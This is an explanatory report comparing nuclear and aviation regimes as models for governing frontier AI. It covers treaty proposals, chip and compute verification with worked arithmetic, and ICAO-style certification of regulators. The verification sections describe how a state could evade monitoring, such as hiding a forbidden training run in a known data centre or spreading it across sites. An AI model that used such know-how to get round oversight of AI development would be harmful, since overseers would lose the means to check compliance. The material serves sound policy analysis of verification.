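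Belfield would build the system gradually. National institutes would test models and share their methods, governments would turn the best methods into common standards, and the agency would begin with checks that reveal little about a company's work, leaving inspections of data centres until last. The expected members are the United States and its allies, because hostility between the United States and China, disputes over chip exports and fear of espionage would probably keep China out. China's absence would make the agency easier to create but much less useful for restraining a race between the two countries.

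Belfield admits that the chip treaty would encourage smuggling, divide countries by whether they are allowed to have a dangerous technology, and possibly worsen relations with China. But he argues that American export controls already do much of this, and that the treaty would at least offer excluded countries a way to regain access.

Governments have since taken up parts of this idea. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for frontier AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Risk assessments before release make sense only if some releases are allowed, so this too is a proposal for supervision.

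The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants to stop development instead. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs, ban research leading towards superintelligence and verify how members use their chips. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could proceed without the catastrophic risks MIRI fears. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective. A former British defence secretary, writing for the London think tank RUSI, also calls for a ban on superintelligence and compares its dangers with those of nuclear war.

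*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The nuclear precedent can support either supervision or a halt, since the NPT permits power stations everywhere but forbids most of its members to build bombs.

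Inspectors have a simpler job under a halt on large training runs, because any such run is a violation and they only have to find it. Under supervision, they must also decide whether a permitted run is safe, which is a much harder scientific question. But a halt requires the leading countries to give up far more, so it would be harder to keep everyone in the agreement.

### How far the comparison holds

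The most obvious objection is that nuclear material is scarce and physical, while anyone with a copy of a model can make more. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the plant with 8 kg less, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no equivalent of material unaccounted for would reveal the theft.

Belfield replies that although software is intangible, making frontier AI takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. An agency could therefore monitor the training run, much as the IAEA monitors enrichment. This is a good answer for new models, as long as progress continues to depend on huge amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that the case would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed that. Monitoring training runs does not help with a model whose weights are already public.

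Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly clear measure of danger. The 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium to 3.67% enrichment, and 60% was clearly much closer to a weapon. AI has no such scale, and the same model can repair software or attack it. One possible response, reported in the nuclear review, is to design AI systems so that outsiders can more easily tell permitted systems from restricted ones. That would be useful, but someone still has to find a technical difference that a developer cannot quickly remove.

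Private companies' lead in AI development is a smaller obstacle to the nuclear model than critics suggest. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but the IAEA's agreements with states also cover private plants, including Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, and Belfield expects that an AI agency would need to watch only five to ten big companies. A more serious obstacle is that the IAEA relies on each government to keep track of its own industry. A government whose testing institute sees models only when companies agree to show them could not make a complete declaration.

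People also disagree about whether advanced AI poses a danger comparable to that of nuclear weapons. Chatham House argues that nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early on, and that fear of nuclear war was a main reason for creating the IAEA and the NPT. Belfield answers that the main governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that independent tests will provide better evidence of how serious the threat is. By September 2026, the UN Security Council had met to discuss existential risks from AI, but IPS Journal criticised the meeting for ignoring jobs, inequality and other social harms. That disagreement is partly about what governments should prioritise, so more evidence about catastrophic risks would not settle it.

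Agreement about the danger was not enough in the nuclear case either. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities worldwide. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work the nuclear review summarises, think the Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. A plan that freezes one country's lead in AI, or withholds chips from its rivals, could fail for the same reason.

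Some critics call the IAEA itself a failure. Belfield responds that most assessments find it remarkably successful at agreeing on safeguards and monitoring compliance. The cases of North Korea and Iran suggest both sides are partly right. Inspectors detected serious problems in both countries but depended on the Security Council to act. Belfield's chip treaty improves on this because exporting countries could act without the Council, though it would have little effect on a country that made its own advanced chips.

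Speed may be the hardest problem. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but agreed on its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s, and six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the Additional Protocol. AI models become outdated in about a year. Belfield finds the IAEA's slow growth encouraging because it shows that a weak agency can become a strong one. Slow growth works if early AI systems cause only limited harm while the agency is learning. MIRI's proposed halt cannot wait for an agency to improve, because it needs effective verification from the start.

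## Checking compliance by counting chips and computation

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start from chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find chips easier to track than the other things a developer needs. Electricity has many other uses, so tracking it would mean watching much of the economy. Data and algorithms take up so little space that inspectors could easily miss them. AI chips are specialised physical objects, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Few companies can design or make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard this narrow supply chain as a good place to monitor.

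### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^14, the run takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

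A developer can use more chips for less time or fewer chips for longer. The last column assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

| Length of run | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 289,000 | 405 megawatts |
| 100 days | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |

These are small numbers by the standards of 2026. In September, the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. A site that size could power about 680,000 H100s and finish the job in just over four days, or in 100 days with about 4% of its power. A forbidden run could therefore take up a small part of a known site, without needing a secret building.

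Small accounting errors also matter at this scale. If inspectors lost track of 1% of such a site's computation over a year, they would miss about 2.5 million chip-days, nearly enough for the whole run. Plutonium accounting has the same problem at large plants. An inspector who visits every three months could also arrive long after a four-day run has ended, and slow detection makes cheating more tempting.

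### Four ways to break the rules

Counting chips is only a first step. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists other claims that a party might need to prove, such as what happened in a training run, how a model scored on tests and how people use it. Baker and colleagues therefore want developers and cloud companies to declare both their large groups of chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

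- Did the declared work really happen as described?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did known data centres do any large undeclared work?
- Does anyone have a large undeclared group of chips?

Someone who wants to cheat will look for the question that inspectors answer worst. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation under three of these questions but only 20% under the fourth, they have little more than a 20% chance of catching a careful government. Expensive improvements to the other three would barely raise that chance.

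### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group more than 20 methods into six layers, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. The methods cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months, so most companies and private users would not be subject to them.

Chips could produce records of the work they do. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of each job, stating which code and data produced which model or output. These records would reveal more than any outside measurement. The chip could also block forbidden jobs, even in a hidden data centre. Nvidia, Google and others already offer simple versions of these security features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they would withstand a determined state. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities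 in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This approach still needs openly reviewed security designs, a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and software that can identify a job even if its owner disguises it. Chip companies would then have to adopt these measures, which might make their chips slower.

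Network taps are separate devices that would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, servers or racks. If the traffic didn't match the declared work, inspectors would know that the declaration was false or that a known data centre was also doing undeclared work. Companies could add taps to existing chips, and engineers could design the taps with security as the top priority. But the most revealing taps would sit between individual chips, which would require changes to proprietary hardware. Taps are also little use on encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key. Researchers still have to design suitable taps and show that the recorded traffic could have come only from the declared job.

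Sensors would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals without reading any data. A site that draws more power than its declared jobs need, or takes unusually long to finish them, may be running undeclared work. Sensor checks are imprecise, which is a serious drawback at a site where 1% of a year's computation is almost enough for an entire training run. They need better estimates of how much time and power each kind of job should take, tests for misleading declarations, and tamper-proof enclosures. Precise measurements might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of them, while one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. To check the declared jobs, inspectors would rerun random parts on chips they trust and see whether they got roughly the same results.

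Taps and sensors cannot reveal a data centre where nobody has installed them, so inspectors would also track chips from the factory to their destruction, checking the location and owner of a random sample. Older chips are a problem because many entered use without records of their location and owner. By one estimate, Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023.

Whistleblower programmes depend on people more than equipment. Employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared and tell inspectors if it was false. Anonymity, rewards and regular meetings with inspectors would encourage them to speak. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, so a large violation could have many witnesses. States could set up such a programme fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well it would work under a government that punishes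 informants. The programme will also become less useful if AI systems take over much of the research and fewer people need to know about it.

Interviews could expose a violation that employees want to keep secret, for instance when their accounts contradict each other. Inspectors would ask only a narrow set of agreed questions to protect confidential work. Interviews need little preparation and have precedents in arms control, but they are less useful when people lie well. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that more reliable lie detectors would help, but they do not recommend developing them, because they could be abused.

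National intelligence agencies could look for all four kinds of violation using informants, intercepted communications and hacking, without the other government's permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. Their evidence is harder for other countries to check, and countries with weak agencies would depend on those with strong ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country might trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States, since each has a reason to do it well.

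Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but some could fail together. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5% if they are independent. It is only 50% if all three succeed or fail together, as they might when the violators are a small, loyal team. The technical layers also depend on some of the same things, including trustworthy chips for analysing the evidence. Six layers are better than one, but nobody will know how much better until skilled opponents have tested them together.

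### Access in place of technology

Much of this work builds on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. Baker and colleagues credit it with the idea of using trusted clusters and rerunning random segments of training to check a developer's claims. Shavit limited the scheme to large-scale computing.

Scher and Thiergart divide the problem by policy goal: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that test results come from the right model. They assume that a well-funded government is trying to cheat, and their example is the United States and China checking each other. RAND's six layers are also meant to work against states that hide violations. People designing ordinary computer security can usually trust somebody, such as the chip designer or the cloud company, but here a government might direct all of them. Baker and colleagues give this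 as one reason why most of the research problems they list had received little or no work by early 2025.

Scher and Thiergart put more weight on access. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report compares this to inspections under the START treaties. Inspectors could also limit how fast data enters and leaves a group of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to join a large training run. Such a limit needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

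Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do so very soon, although most of the methods in the report need years of research. Both can be true only if governments grant a great deal of access until those methods are ready. South Africa granted nuclear inspectors such access, but it was trying to prove that it had given up its weapons. A government that expects to gain from a secret training run would want to hide it, so the methods that are not yet ready would matter most in its case.

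Research in 2026 has not closed the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist "at governance grade", including computation meters built into chips and mathematical proof that a training run obeyed the rules. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for more modest checks that could be working in about a year. These would show whether exported chips are still in an authorised place, whether the buyer or user is legitimate, and whether the chips are used for a prohibited purpose. The US export control bureau, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. The bureau can already refuse export licences, which gives it some power to make companies cooperate. An international inspectorate would have to obtain such power by treaty.

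Nuclear inspection offers ideas beyond counting plutonium. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one for possible use on AI. Baker and colleagues borrow one of them, the inspection of a building during construction to check for hidden rooms. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

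### Inspecting without learning secrets

Inspectors need evidence about a developer's models, data and code, the things a rival would most like to steal. Proposed solutions try to limit what inspectors learn.

Confidential computing can test whether a developer kept a rule without revealing anything else. The developer and the inspector encrypt their information and send it to a chip that decrypts it only for a program both have approved. The program runs the test without showing the model to the inspector or the test questions to the developer, and the chip signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. The pilot is evidence that the method can work between willing partners. But a hostile state would have much more reason to attack the hardware, and Baker and colleagues expect current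 versions to be hackable.

A pass or fail result is one bit of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters contains 16 trillion bits, so an inspector receiving 1,000 results a day would need more than 40 million years to collect that many. Restricting inspectors to such results protects research ideas much less than it protects the parameters, since a valuable idea might fit in a paragraph. Developers would therefore have to examine the questions being tested as well as how much information the results release.

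Taps and sensors raise a similar worry, because one side could build them to spy on the other or sabotage its chips. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, public design, watch the devices being made, and take apart a random sample. The devices would have no internet connection. All of this is slow, and each side needs enough experts to find a fault the other has tried to hide.

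Sensitive analysis could also take place in a separate, jointly guarded facility. The inspecting side would supply and protect the computers so it could trust the results, while the inspected side would control the building's communications and check people as they left. A third-party operator might be easier to trust than a rival government, but it could take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.

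Secrecy makes inspections less flexible. A fixed test reveals little confidential information, but its designers have to anticipate every kind of violation. A human auditor can follow up on a suspicious result but will learn more confidential information by doing so. Baker and colleagues, citing *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), mention physically isolating auditors who volunteer for this. AI auditors could investigate in the same way and then have their memories erased, though it is unclear when they will be reliable enough. If the inspection methods are published, outside experts can find flaws in them, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that the same research could show evaders how to avoid detection.

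Declared data centres could become targets. Baker and colleagues respond to this concern by noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. That is a good precedent for two powers that can deter each other, but it is less reassuring for a country in Iran's position. Chips designed to prevent forbidden work carry a further risk, because whoever controls the restrictions could shut down a rival's industry. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that risk, but it would also let any one of them block a shutdown.

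### What compute cannot settle

Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. If that amount halves every year, then after three years a developer could match the earlier 100-day run with about 3,600 chips instead of 29,000, or 1,800 if chips had also become twice as fast. A fixed limit on computation would then allow much more capable systems than intended, and lowering the limit to compensate would make it apply to more and more companies.

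For this reason, Baker and colleagues think verification should cover the newest systems and give societies time to prepare defences before others catch up. They do not expect it to keep any particular capability out of reach forever. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or some expensive experiments, but this would be costly. The research ban in MIRI's proposed halt (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would be harder to check through compute accounting, because research that uses few chips would leave less to detect. Inspectors would have to rely more on people and documents.

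Spreading computation over many sites weakens any rule that applies to data centres one at a time. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips, and think inspectors might have to monitor groups as small as 5,000 chips. Whistleblowers and interviews could still help, since a widely dispersed project would probably involve many people. But a scheme that began with five or ten big companies could end up covering hundreds of sites, including some that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

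A limit on training also misses capability that developers add afterwards by using more computation for each answer or improving the software around the model. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover these later stages. Inspectors would then need to monitor every running copy of a model, which is possible only if its weights have not escaped. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a heavily secured data centre and monitoring that site closely. This rule would be reasonable for a closed model, but it would prohibit publishing the weights of any model it covered.

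Many rules have little to do with computation. The methods Baker and colleagues describe can test compliance with a precisely stated rule about models, data or code, but they do not show whether compliance makes a system safe. A low score on a test for dangerous knowledge, for example, is reassuring only if the test is good. The methods also do not necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity or ownership. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Checking duties such as reporting accidents promptly or giving safety staff enough authority would mean examining how companies behave and whether national regulators enforce those duties.

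## Certifying national regulators: the aviation model

ICAO checks whether each country's government has the laws, staff and procedures to apply common aviation standards. It does not inspect airlines, license pilots, approve aircraft or fine anyone, and other governments decide how to respond when a country falls short. This approach is attractive for AI rules that inspectors cannot check by counting chips, because national regulators could check compliance in their own countries and an international body could check the regulators.

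### The agreement reached in Chicago

Delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to write rules for peacetime flying. The United States, which led the world in aircraft production, wanted airlines to compete freely. Britain feared American domination and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The two countries never settled this dispute. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, technical subcommittees meanwhile agreed on weather reporting, air traffic control and pilot licensing, and governments later arranged landing rights in bilateral deals.

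The resulting Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention, had 52 signatories, and ICAO now has 193 members, according to AIN (2024). The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970, so the regime grew for a quarter century without one of the two superpowers.

ICAO's standards fill 19 annexes to the convention. Its governing council adopts a new standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. National regulators then write it into domestic law and use it to certify aircraft, crews and airlines.

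Article 33 of the convention provides for mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's certificate in place of its own inspection. If Brazil certifies an aircraft on its register as airworthy, Portugal must accept the certificate, as long as Brazil's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline might need separate approval from every country it served.

Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference. This makes membership easier for countries that cannot or will not apply every rule, but the arrangement depends on governments knowing how their own rules differ from ICAO's. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO.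 About 80% have trouble identifying significant differences and publishing them for pilots and airlines.

### Auditing the regulator

ICAO began its universal audits in 1999. Between 2022 and 2024, auditors chose from a list of 790 questions, leaving out those that did not apply to a country, such as questions about aircraft design in a country that designs none. They marked each remaining answer satisfactory or not satisfactory and calculated a score called effective implementation:

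effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 600 satisfactory answers to 750 applicable questions scores 80%. Every question counts equally, so a missing procedure for updating regulations lowers the score as much as a missing procedure for restricting an unsafe airline. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

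The average for 159 countries rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 69% for 2025, while the trade site Aviación al Día gives 69.8%. The average hides large differences between the eight elements that auditors examine, and between regions:

| Element of oversight | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Western and central Africa, 2024 |
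|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| A working authority with staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% | 65.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 48.5% |
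| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

Western and central African countries score above the world average on their aviation laws but far below it on fixing the problems they find. Worldwide, the score for resolving safety problems rose by only two points in ten years. An AI body that judged countries mainly by their laws would miss this weakness. Staff shortages are a common cause. ICAO found that 45% of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified people, partly because airlines and other employers pay more. CAISI has the same difficulty competing with AI companies for staff.

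After a poor audit, a country proposes corrections, and ICAO closes each finding only when it has verified the evidence. It can check new laws and written procedures remotely but has to visit to see whether inspections happen. Other countries may help, as when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyzstan's staff on site after a 2016 audit. The most serious problems lead to a "significant safety concern", which ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, a public page of country scores, defines as insufficient oversight by the state. The designation does not necessarily mean that any particular airline is unsafe.

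Nigeria scored 70.12% in an ICAO audit in 2023, and Aviation Metric's *Nigeria’s NCAA fails ICAO audit, gets 70%* reported that the country had 60 to 90 days to close many of the gaps. A follow-up mission in April 2026 raised its score to 91.45%, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*. South Africa received a preliminary score of 95.12% the same month, which the law firm Deneys says put it eighth in the world.

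Scores also fall between audits. ICAO compared 89 pairs of successive audits over ten years and found a lower score in 39 of them, by an average of 15 points. An old score is therefore weak evidence of how a regulator works today, and many scores are old. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) counted only 20 audit activities and seven postponements in 2025. Even if all 20 had been full audits of different countries, auditing every member at that rate would take almost ten years. ICAO is considering whether results should expire.

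### Where the penalty comes from

Governments with large aviation markets can keep foreign airlines out of their airspace, a power ICAO lacks. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign regulators as Category 1 if they meet ICAO standards and Category 2 if they do not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add routes. US airlines also cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

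Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, so its airlines could not add routes to the United States while travel recovered from the pandemic. South Korea lost its Category 1 rating in August 2001 and regained it that December. The prospect of losing business evidently persuades some governments to act quickly, though Mexico took more than two years to regain Category 1.

The EU Air Safety List, which dates from 2006, goes further because the European Commission can use it to ban one airline or every airline that a particular country oversees. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, let a few back in 2009 and cleared the rest in 2018. In June 2025, the list covered 169 airlines, 142 of them because the Commission had found serious weaknesses in the regulators of 17 countries. In 2023, China recognised foreign crew licences only if the requirements behind them met ICAO standards,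 according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023).

Unlike penalties under the nuclear regime, these don't depend on the Security Council, so no permanent member can veto an American rating or a European ban. A government that imposes one is protecting its own passengers, so it doesn't need much goodwill towards other countries. But the power belongs to countries with valuable markets. The United States can pressure Mexico's regulator far more easily than a small country can pressure the FAA. A country-wide ban also hurts airlines that are well run but have a poor regulator.

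### Whether oversight saves lives

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has compared the risk of flying in different countries for decades. Barnett's measure is the chance that a passenger who boards a randomly chosen flight will die on it:

death risk per boarding = sum of the share of passengers killed on each flight ÷ number of flights

Suppose that in 10 million flights, one crash kills everyone on board and another kills a tenth of the passengers. The risk is 1.1 in 10 million, or about one in 9 million. Aircraft size does not affect this measure, so a crash that kills all 20 people on a small plane counts the same as one that kills all 300 on a large one.

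In *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records* (2010), Barnett estimated the risk for 2000 to 2007 at about one in 14 million on airlines from rich countries, one in 2 million in the more advanced developing countries, and one in 800,000 in the rest. *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?* (2020) put the risk for 2008 to 2017 at one in 33.1 million in the safest group, which by then included China, one in 7.4 million in a middle group, and one in 1.2 million in the remaining countries. The risk had fallen in all three groups, but in the last it was still about 28 times that in the first.

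Weak oversight could explain part of this gap, but poorer countries also tend to have older aircraft, less navigation equipment and younger airlines, and some have dangerous mountains or weather. Wealth does not explain the whole gap either, since China is poorer than several countries in the middle group. In the 2010 paper, Barnett suggested that deference to authority might contribute, for instance if a junior pilot hesitates to correct a captain. An earlier study by Barnett and Alexander Wang found that on routes between rich and poor countries, airlines from both groups had about the same death risk. That could mean that airports and air traffic control matter more than an airline's home regulator, that airlines from poorer countries put their best crews and aircraft on those routes, or that rich countries' regulators keep those airlines careful.

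Evidence linking ICAO's audits directly to fewer accidents is weaker. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number expected if the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. The actual number is lower, but the comparison has no control group. Aircraft technology improved over the same period, and ICAO lists this among the causes.

A voluntary audit run by the airline association IATA gives a more direct comparison. In 2025, airlines on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, while others had 2.55 (InTravel Report, 2026). However, the audit examines airlines rather than states. Careful airlines are also probably more likely to seek and pass it, so the figures do not show how much the audit itself helps. Fatal accidents are so rare that a single year can mislead. Two crashes, of an Air India flight and an American regional jet,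 caused over 77% of all deaths on board in 2025.

Effective oversight very likely prevents accidents, but nobody can say how many lives a ten-point increase in an ICAO audit score would save. Ratings of AI regulators would be even harder to validate, because there is no agreed count of AI accidents and no unit comparable to a flight for calculating an accident rate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

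The FAA had a large staff, long experience and an ICAO score far above the world average. But American law let it delegate many certification checks to Boeing employees. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit for these checks, supervised by an FAA office of around 45. During development, Boeing raised the most that MCAS could move the tail stabiliser at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA officials did not know about the change or did not understand what it meant. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds.

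After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Mutual recognition spread the error to other countries, which relied on the FAA, Europe's regulator or both. Europe's regulator had itself checked only selected parts of the MAX's design and relied on the FAA for much of the rest, as was normal between the two. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and Europe on 12 March. The FAA, which knew the aircraft best, did not ground it until 13 March.

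In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who work on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and began to hand back part of that job only in September 2025. Foreign regulators became less trusting of the FAA. It cleared the redesigned MAX in November 2020, but Europe's regulator waited until January 2021, after its own review and test flights, and China's waited until December 2021. The extra checks gave some protection against another American mistake, but they reduced the efficiency that recognition is supposed to provide.

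Changes to design approval did not fix poor manufacturing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts meant to hold it in place.

The case is a warning for AI, where delegation is even more tempting because developers understand their models better than officials do and already run most of the safety tests. Even in aviation, ICAO found in its airworthiness audits that a little under half of its members had no effective process for overseeing the people or organisations to which they delegated checks. If most frontier developers work in two countries, certification would make all other countries depend on those two countries' regulators, and a mistake by either could affect users worldwide.

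### Certifying countries to develop AI

Trager and colleagues want to apply this model to civilian AI. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions whose regulators adopt those standards and can enforce them. This is called jurisdictional certification because the organisation would certify a country's system of regulation, not individual companies or models.

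In their example, a certified country would have to license three things:

- the development and release of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^24 operations
- companies that train models above a set size, which would have to show that their systems are secure
- data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers

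The first figure is now outdated, though the proposal says that regulators would have to revise it. On the assumptions used earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, about 290 H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in 100 days, so the rule would now cover many companies far from the frontier.

Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade. They would refuse to import products made using AI from those countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them. A stronger version would require countries to impose these restrictions in order to be certified themselves. Punishment would then happen by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. Usually, governments have to find the will to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues admit that launching the stronger version would take more political will,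 and that if one major market left, others could follow.

Domestic regulators would inspect developers, so a developer's secrets would mostly stay within its own country. Some would still leak through the standards. To set a sensible limit on computation, for example, the organisation might need to know how efficient the best algorithms have become. A government could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons, but others might then be less willing to adopt it. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf instead of paying to build an expert agency.

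The import ban would be hard to enforce. Officials can see an airliner from a banned country when it lands, but AI-written code inside a car or a payroll system isn't labelled, and a foreign company could use an uncertified model without telling anyone. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on selling access to particular models would be easier to apply than a ban on every product made with their help.

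In November 2026, Regroup Playbook made a different case for an "ICAO for AI". The body would follow the division of 1944, setting common safety rules while leaving disputes over export controls and access to compute to bilateral deals or smaller coalitions. It would also copy aviation's practice of encouraging people to report accidents by not punishing honest mistakes.

These two plans reflect opposite lessons from aviation. Regroup Playbook would keep safety talks away from the trade dispute, while Trager and colleagues would use trade to enforce safety. Aviation does both by separating safety from fares and routes while making market access depend on safety. This is harder in AI because chips are both a valuable traded good and the main means of enforcement. Leaving chips out of an agreement would make it easier to reach but much weaker.

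### Judging whether different rules are equivalent

Countries regulate AI differently, so certifiers need a way to tell whether two regulatory systems protect people equally well. Turobov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that governments should compare results instead of demanding identical rules. A project at Cambridge's Bennett School analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and found similar priorities behind different methods. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific group APEC emphasises human authority over decisions, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov sees both as ways to make AI decisions open to examination and challenge.

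Aviation supports part of this argument, since Article 33 requires another country's requirements to be good enough, not identical. But aviation has a written minimum to measure them against. The Cambridge documents show what governments say they want, which is weaker evidence than what their rules achieve. Telling people that an AI system rejected their loan does not give them anyone to appeal to, and an official who can overrule the system may never tell them it was involved. A certifier would have to decide how much each of these protections is worth.

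It may be easier to compare institutions than technical rules. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), a paper on certification programmes generally, recommends emphasising governance criteria that will stay useful and changing technical criteria as AI develops. Most of ICAO's eight elements would need little adaptation. Auditors could ask whether an AI regulator has qualified staff, the legal right to inspect, and a record of fixing problems, whatever models companies are building that year. But as the 737 MAX shows, a regulator can do well on such questions and still approve a dangerous product.

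### Conditions that AI lacks

Aviation regulators share fairly precise ideas of what makes an aircraft safe. For large airliners, a designer must show that a failure likely to be catastrophic is extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. The calculation can be wrong if its assumptions are wrong, as MCAS showed, but regulators in different countries can at least check the same calculation. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. According to Regroup Playbook, companies that want to audit AI models are still waiting for a globally recognised benchmark.

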